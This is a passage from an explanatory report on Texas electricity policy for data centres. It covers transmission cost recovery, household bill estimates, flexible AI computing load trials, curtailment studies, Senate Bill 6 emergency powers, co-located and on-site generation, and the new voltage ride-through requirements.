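The largest gap concerns wider upgrades, such as a new line 100 miles from the data centre. In March the PUCT's staff recommended that large loads pay part of these costs and a minimum charge for 10 to 15 years, according to K&L Gates' *Request for Comments on Texas PUCT Draft Report Regarding Transmission Cost Recovery* (2026). The July proposal lengthened the minimum charge but left the cost of wider upgrades in everyone's rates. The commission only asked whether to widen the definition to include lines that a batch study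 recommends for a particular customer. Masum (2026), in *Who Pays for the High-Powered Grid that Data Centers Need?*, calls this the main open question.

### If the data centres never arrive

Life:Powered estimates that the 765-kV programme could add more than $3 billion a year to transmission charges. That is about 9% of the construction cost, a believable figure for interest, profit, taxes and upkeep. The table spreads $3 billion over different amounts of demand. It assumes that 85,000 MW of existing demand is charged at the January rate, which brings in $5.8 billion a year, and that a household draws 4 kW at the peak.

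| Case | Demand that pays (MW) | Rate per MW | Household's yearly share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | 85,000 | $68,550 | $274 |
| Lines built, no data centres | 85,000 | $103,800 | $415 |
| Lines built, 30,000 MW of data centres pay in full | 115,000 | $76,800 | $307 |
| Lines built, the same data centres avoid 80% of 4CP | 91,000 | $97,000 | $388 |

If the data centres never open, the household pays $141 more a year. Texas Scorecard reports an estimate of $200, which would be right for a house that draws nearly 6 kW. If 30,000 MW of data centres open and pay the transmission charges in full, the increase is $33. The household's share would return to $274 only if data centres added about 44,000 MW of paying demand. Data centres that open but avoid the charges do very little to lower what households pay.

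These amounts leave out the other transmission projects in ERCOT's $55.5 billion total. They are also based on the assumption that oil companies and factories add no demand, which is too pessimistic for the Permian lines.

A 20-year minimum bill would put much of this risk on developers, as long as they can pay. At the January rate, a 1,000 MW site would owe about $1.4 billion over 20 years. Batch Zero's standard security of $50 million would cover less than nine months of those payments. Many developers set up a separate company for each site, and if that company fails, everyone else has to pay its remaining bills. A contract guaranteed by a large technology company would protect households far better than the same contract with a developer that has no tenant.

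On 18 September 2026, the PUCT softened one of its protections when it adopted the connection standards required by Senate Bill 6. It dropped a non-refundable fee it had proposed in March and gave developers more time to start drawing power (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). The July proposal would have used those fees to reduce transmission rates for everyone.

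Forfeited security would still help other customers a little. Under the terms proposed in July, a utility would first deduct what it had spent on a developer who withdrew, return a fifth of the remainder and use the rest to lower rates, Masum explains. If the utility had spent $20 million of a $50 million deposit, the developer would get back $6 million and other customers would receive $24 million. That one-time payment would cover about three days of the $3 billion annual cost of the 765-kV lines.

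## Data centres that cut demand or bring their own power

A data centre that draws no power from the grid when it is most strained doesn't add to the demand planners must cover at those times. Its owner can postpone or move computing, run backup generators, discharge batteries or build a power plant on the site. These options are attractive in Texas because a major transmission line takes at least five years to complete, while a data centre takes about two. But the best-documented cuts in demand so far come from clusters of a few hundred chips.

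### Ways to draw less from the grid

The table shows each method applied to a 1 GW site. The times for computing come from the field trials described below. The costs are based on generators that burn 70 gallons of diesel per MWh at $4 a gallon, batteries that cost $200 per kilowatt-hour of storage, and gas turbines that cost the same as in the earlier three-turbine example.

| Method | Time to act | How long it lasts | Cost |
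|---|---|---|---|
| Slow or pause computing | About a minute | 2 to 10 hours, for cuts of 10% to 40% | Late or lost computing |
| Move computing to another site | About 15 minutes | While the other site has spare computers | Spare computers, slightly slower answers |
| Backup diesel generators | Under a minute | Until fuel or permitted hours run out | $280 per MWh for fuel |
| Four-hour batteries | Under a second | 4 hours at full power | $800 million |
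| Gas plant on the site | Minutes to hours, or at once if already running | As long as gas arrives | $1.44 billion, or $2.4 billion with no grid connection |

Many data centres already own generators, so running them for a few hours is usually the cheapest way to draw less power from the grid, but it is also the dirtiest. The Nicholas Institute, an environmental policy centre at Duke University, reports a concern that diesel generators built for rare blackouts could run much more often if grid operators disconnect data centres at times of peak demand.

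Stopping the computers costs much more. If an AI chip uses 1.5 kW, including its share of the cooling, and rents for $3 an hour, it earns $2,000 per megawatt-hour. On the difficult evenings of summer 2026, wholesale prices peaked at between $378 and $781 per megawatt-hour, so the owner would have kept the chips running. A cryptocurrency miner earns far less per megawatt-hour and would have stopped. A forecaster who applied the miners' 85% cut to 10 GW of AI data centres would leave out 8.5 GW of demand.

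*Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a mining company that at times cut its Texas load by 95% and in one month earned more from these cuts than from mining. It also reports that more than 750 MW of mining load had registered with ERCOT as controllable, which means ERCOT can lower it through the market, as it does a power plant's output.

AI tasks also differ in how easily they can be delayed. Engineers can pause a model's training and resume from a saved copy, but a person waiting for a chatbot's answer will notice a delay of a few seconds. Norris and colleagues cite an estimate that training accounts for 30% of a model's yearly energy use and answering users for 60%. A site with that mix could cut its demand by roughly 30% by pausing all its training. A site that only trains models could cut far more, and one that only serves users might cut very little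 unless it can send the work elsewhere.

### What the field trials measured

Emerald AI, which sells software for controlling data centres' power use, led the best-known trials. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on 256 chips in a commercial data centre in Phoenix. On two days in May 2025, the software cut the cluster's power by 25% for three hours, with a 15-minute ramp at each end. It did this by slowing or pausing jobs within preset limits. Some jobs could run up to 10% slower, others up to 25% or 50%, and the software left the most urgent ones alone. All the jobs finished within their limits.

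*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, more demanding trial in London. A 130 kW cluster ran for five days while the utility National Grid and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) sent it instructions, some with no warning. The cluster cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds in one test and by 40% in about a minute in others. It also held cuts of 10% to 40% for between two and ten hours, and met all of its more than 200 power targets. But its jobs were training, fine-tuning and batch processing, which are the easiest to delay.

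Williams and colleagues tested the harder case with two 60 kW clusters, one in Virginia and one in Chicago. They limited the Virginia chips' power for three hours, and about 10% of the requests moved to Chicago, where power use rose by 3.1 kW. Answers from Virginia took about 30 milliseconds longer to begin, which few users would notice. A benchmarking program generated the requests, although the researchers call them live traffic.

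These results are good evidence that software can deliver a modest cut in demand precisely, but weak evidence that it could do so at a gigawatt site. Such a site is about 7,700 times the size of the London cluster and has cooling and electrical systems that the trials hardly tested. Moving computing work elsewhere lowers ERCOT's total demand only if the work leaves Texas, though moving it from Dallas to Abilene could relieve a full transmission line.

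### Giving up 50 hours a year

A 1 GW site that switches off completely for 50 hours a year cuts its annual use of 8,760 GWh by 50 GWh, or about 0.6%. Spreading the same cut over more hours helps the grid much less. The last column uses ERCOT's provisional summer reserve target of 22%.

| The site's commitment | Energy given up (GWh) | Demand at the net peak (MW) | Counted supply needed (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
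| None | 0 | 1,000 | 1,220 |
| 25% cut for 200 hours | 50 | 750 | 915 |
| 40% cut for 125 hours | 50 | 600 | 732 |
| Full cut for 50 hours | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The full cut replaces about three gas turbines, which would cost roughly $158 million a year to own at $1,200 per kW with a private loan. That is about $3,200 for each megawatt-hour of the 50 GWh the site gives up. The lost computing would be worth $100 million at $2,000 per MWh, and diesel for the same hours would cost about $14 million, so either option is cheaper than the turbines. But Texas has no capacity market, so most of the saving goes to other people, and the site's owner has little reason to commit to the cut.

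The benefit also shrinks as more sites join. If hours are ranked by net load, starting from the record of 75.7 GW, and each is assumed to be 0.08 GW lower than the one before, the 51st hour is about 4 GW below the record. If data centres switch off completely for the top 50 hours, the first 4 GW don't raise the net peak. With 10 GW, net load in the 51st hour would reach 81.7 GW, so the grid would need another 6 GW of supply.

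Operators could do better by having sites take turns. Every site would still switch off in the hardest hour, but fewer would have to in each successively easier hour, and none outside the hardest 100. If sites switched off for an average of 50 hours each, the grid could then fit 8 GW. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes operators know in advance which hours will be the hardest.

### The Duke study and its critics

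Norris and colleagues at Duke University made a similar calculation for 22 grid regions, using real hourly demand from 2016 to 2024. For each region, they took the highest summer and winter peaks of those nine years as the limit the grid can serve. They then added a constant block of new demand to every hour and counted whatever exceeded the limit as energy the new customers would have to give up. They adjusted the size of the block until the average energy given up over the nine years matched a chosen percentage.

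| Energy given up | New load in ERCOT (GW) | New load in all 22 regions (GW) | Hours a year with some cut, average region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 6.5 | 76 | 85 |
| 0.5% | 10.0 | 98 | 177 |
| 1% | 14.7 | 126 | 366 |

Cuts lasted about two hours on average, and in almost 90% of the affected hours the new customers could keep at least half of their power.

Norris and colleagues acknowledge that they left out transmission limits and the time plants need to start. They also tested total demand, whereas the hardest hour to supply in Texas now comes after sunset. But they did not count the reserves that grids hold above their past peaks, which would make room for more new demand.

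The study's average also includes years when ERCOT's demand was much lower, and because the grid is growing fast, this makes the cuts look smaller than they would be today. The study takes ERCOT's summer limit from 2023, when demand peaked at about 85.5 GW. The 2016 peak was only about 71 GW, so another 10 GW could have run all that summer without any cuts. In July 2026, demand exceeded the study's limit by more than 5 GW, even without an added flexible block.

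The strongest criticism is about how deep the cuts must be. Johnson, Blanford and Bistline (2026), in *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom*, simulated 16 American regions with the power plants and batteries that existed in 2024. They found that the country could add 50 GW of constant load while cutting less than 0.1% of that load's energy, in no more than 20 hours a year. But in 14 of the 16 regions, the new customers would have to cut more than 90% of their load in at least one hour, compared with the 25% that the Phoenix cluster cut.

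A site that can't stop its computers needs enough generators or batteries to cover almost its whole load. Johnson and colleagues note that this may just move the power plant behind the customer's meter, where it runs for a few hours a year and needs the same scarce equipment. They put the practical national total at about half the 100 GW claimed by an alliance that Google, Nvidia and Emerald AI launched in September 2026.

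The two studies agree closely on Texas. Johnson and colleagues use a forecast that data centres will add 49 GW of demand nationwide between 2024 and 2030, roughly 7 GW of it in Texas. Without new power plants, the Texas sites would have to give up about 0.2% of their energy. Norris and colleagues found that the state's grid could take on 6.5 GW of new demand if the new users gave up 0.25% of their energy.

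Johnson and colleagues call their results upper bounds, but this is only partly right because they assume that no region had spare supply in 2024, and Texas has since added many solar farms and batteries. Even so, flexible operation probably makes room for roughly 5 to 15 GW in Texas. That is large compared with recent growth, but a small part of the 84 GW rise that ERCOT's chief executive expects by 2032.

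Flexibility could matter more over the long term, because it could let planners build fewer plants. *Shift or curtail?* (Khanal, Roh and colleagues, 2026) modelled PJM, the large eastern grid, with 50% of data centre load able to move to another time or place and 20% able to switch off. By 2038, PJM would need 44 GW less gas capacity and its costs would be 6% lower. Without a carbon limit, however, emissions would rise by 33%, because old coal plants would run more in place of the gas plants that were not built.

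The saving is $5.40 per MWh of data centre demand, or about $47 million a year for a 1 GW site. A delayed connection can cost up to $300 million, so a faster connection is a better incentive than a share of the savings.

### Emergency cuts under Senate Bill 6

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (Senate Bill 6) also gave ERCOT new powers over large customers. One part applies to sites of 75 MW or more with backup generators that can supply at least half of their demand. Once ERCOT has used all the reserves available in the market, except those that respond automatically to frequency, it can require these sites to run their generators or cut their load. The law doesn't exempt them from pollution limits.

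Another part applies when utilities are already cutting off customers to protect the grid. Any customer that connects to the transmission network after 2025 must first have equipment that lets its utility reduce its load in such an emergency. Critical industrial sites and gas facilities are exempt.

The law also created a voluntary service that pays large customers to cut demand when ERCOT expects an emergency. ERCOT must give at least 24 hours' notice, and customers must stay off until the emergency ends or they can safely return. These terms suit a winter storm better than a summer evening with little wind. On 23 August 2026 the day-ahead wind forecast was far too high, so ERCOT could easily have missed the deadline for giving notice. The service also excludes most miners because they already respond to wholesale prices.

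ERCOT reported in June 2026 that the Large Load Curtailment Manager, its new control-room system for sending these orders, was due to go live late that month. The first version covers only data centres that share a site with an existing power plant. ERCOT planned to spend the rest of the year getting live data from large loads into the system and preparing companies to receive its instructions. The rules on registration and performance were still to come.

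Forecasters have to decide how to count load that ERCOT can switch off. Suppose 5 GW of data centres open on the earlier example grid, which has 115 GW of counted supply, 100 GW of firm demand and a 15% margin. If the data centres are firm customers, the margin falls to 9.5%. If ERCOT can rely on cutting them off, it stays at 15%. An analyst who leaves them out of demand and also adds their 5 GW of backup generators to supply gets 20%, but has counted the same generators twice.

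As of July, the timing of the "kill switch" that cuts off data centres in simulations for the Texas reliability assessment still had to be "figured out", according to Hanson and colleagues. If the model cuts data centres before it records a shortage, Texas could come closer to meeting its reliability standard without any new power plants. Leaving those cuts out of the shortage count would be reasonable for sites with tested generators, but for other sites it would hide real power cuts.

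Senate Bill 6 makes emergency cuts mandatory, so developers don't get an earlier connection by accepting them. However, Norris and colleagues report that ERCOT proposed studying controllable loads as flexible under its 2022 interim process, which might let more megawatts connect. Khanal and colleagues cite a simulation of an artificial Texas grid in which flexible operation gave a 2 GW data centre up to 21% more possible sites and cut the time needed to connect it from years to months.

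Federal regulators are pushing other grids in the same direction. In June 2026 they ordered the six grid operators they oversee to justify or reform their terms for large loads and to develop services for flexible ones. Khanal and colleagues report that the regulators also rejected PJM's plan to cut power to new large customers, specifically those without their own supply, before everyone else.

### Data centres beside existing power plants

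A developer can avoid waiting for new transmission lines by building next to a power plant that is already running. Like buying power from an existing reactor, this adds nothing to the state's supply. If a 500 MW gas plant switches to serving a new data centre next door, the rest of the grid loses 500 MW.

Senate Bill 6 requires the plant's owner to notify ERCOT, which has 120 days to study the effects. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT) then has 60 days to approve the arrangement, reject it or set conditions. If it misses the deadline, the arrangement goes ahead. A gas plant that was available to the grid before must still be available when ERCOT expects an emergency. The PUCT has since put these steps into a detailed rule.

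In an early case, on 23 July 2026, the PUCT approved a 260 MW AI data centre beside a wind farm of about the same size. It was the second data centre on the site, and together they would use about 525 MW. According to Utility Dive, the new one must be able to cut its entire load within 30 minutes in an emergency, and it can't take payment for doing so. Its developer, Crusoe, argued that this was disproportionate because the first data centre already faced similar conditions.

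The commission's decision makes sense for the grid. On a calm evening with wind at 9% of capacity, the wind farm would produce about 24 MW while the two data centres drew about 500 MW from elsewhere. But Crusoe's objection has some basis, since the cut is much larger than what the wind farm could have supplied to the grid at that hour.

Chris Talley, co-founder of the company GridTracker, said that such sites now essentially need full backup power, but called this an "untested assumption". Amazon and Vistra's plan for a data centre campus beside the Comanche Peak nuclear plant, whose output is reliable in almost any weather, may be a better test.

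### New gas plants on the site

A data centre developer that builds a new power plant adds supply and can choose how much to depend on the grid. State regulators permitted about 360 MW of gas turbines at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene. Much larger projects are still only planned. In 2025 the developer Pacifico Energy announced 5 GW of off-grid power for data centres in Pecos County, almost as much as the combined capacity of all the gas plants with state loans. Developers who want their own plants face the same turbine shortage as power companies.

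Official figures only partly measure this capacity. A plant that never connects to the grid doesn't need to join ERCOT's queue, so the 76.7 GW of gas projects in the queue doesn't measure on-site power. Hanson and colleagues report continued growth in gas generators above 1 MW on local distribution networks, but these generators serve many kinds of customers.

A forecast should count a data centre with its own generators according to how much power the site can draw from the grid. For example, a 1,000 MW site with 800 MW of its own gas turbines needs 200 MW from the grid on most days. If the grid has to replace the turbines when they fail, transmission planners should allow for the full 1,000 MW. A supply study can either count 1,000 MW of demand and add the turbines to supply at their capacity credit, or count only the demand expected to remain after the turbines' output is subtracted. Counting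 200 MW of demand and also adding the turbines' 800 MW to supply would count them twice and overstate the grid's spare capacity by 800 MW.

On-site plants can also be temporary. If a developer runs turbines for three years while waiting for a grid connection, the site's demand does not appear on the grid at first, then arrives all at once. A forecaster who sees only grid meter readings could mistake that for sudden growth.

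### Many sites disconnecting at once

Although data centres can help the grid with planned cuts in demand, sudden cuts can damage it. When lightning strikes a power line, the voltage dips over a wide area until equipment isolates the fault, usually in a fraction of a second. Data centres switch to batteries during such dips to protect their computers. If many switch at once, demand on the grid drops while power plants are still producing as much as before. Frequency and voltage then rise, which can make more equipment disconnect and turn a routine fault into a blackout.

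Gravois (2026) told an ERCOT working group in *Large Electronic Load Ride-Through Requirements* that this had happened many times over three years, on a smaller scale, even though the grid's protection had worked properly. In June 2026, ERCOT identified four groups of large loads in West, Far West and northern Texas that could together drop more than 3,200 MW after a single fault. None was yet above the level ERCOT considers risky, but they could exceed it if every approved site reached full power.

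The PUCT approved a remedy on 9 July, and it took effect on 1 August. The rule requires large computing sites to stay connected during, or "ride through", common disturbances. The table gives the voltage limits ERCOT published.

| Voltage (% of normal) | Minimum time a site must stay connected |
|---|---|
| Above 120 | None |
| 110 to 120 | 1 second |
| 90 to 110 | No time limit |
| 80 to 90 | 2 seconds |
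| 50 to 80 | 0.5 seconds |
| 35 to 50 | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 35 | 0.15 seconds |

A site may reduce its demand during a deep voltage dip, but it must return to at least 90% of its earlier demand within two seconds of the voltage recovering to 90% of normal. Sites must also stay connected while the grid's frequency is between 58.8 and 61.2 hertz (normally 60), and for almost five minutes if it moves somewhat outside that range.

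The rule will do more to keep the danger from growing than to remove it. Sites that were running or had ERCOT's approval to draw power by 14 November 2025 are exempt unless they make major changes, as are some others with signed agreements and completed studies. Most of the large loads that ERCOT had approved by June 2026 already had approval in autumn 2025, so most of the sites behind the 3,200 MW estimate are probably exempt. ERCOT's *New Ride-through Requirements for Large Computational Facilities* (2026) says that exempt sites may have to reduce their use at times to protect the grid.

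Enforcement is also slow. A site that fails has 90 days to find the cause, another 90 to write a plan and 180 more to carry it out, but ERCOT can disconnect the site immediately if it poses an imminent risk.

Industry groups had asked for later exemption dates and looser limits. Large power users also argued that ERCOT has no authority over retail customers, and a lawsuit was possible, according to E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*. Texas RE's *Large Load Development* reports that NERC is working on its own standards for computing loads. A successful challenge in Texas might therefore only delay similar requirements.

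The same physics limits how ERCOT can use flexible demand. If 5 GW of data centres obeyed an emergency order within 40 seconds, the drop in demand would be larger than the one ERCOT fears from a fault. If they all returned at once, the sudden rise in demand could also cause problems. The Phoenix trial avoided both with its 15-minute ramps, and ERCOT would similarly need to stagger its instructions across sites.
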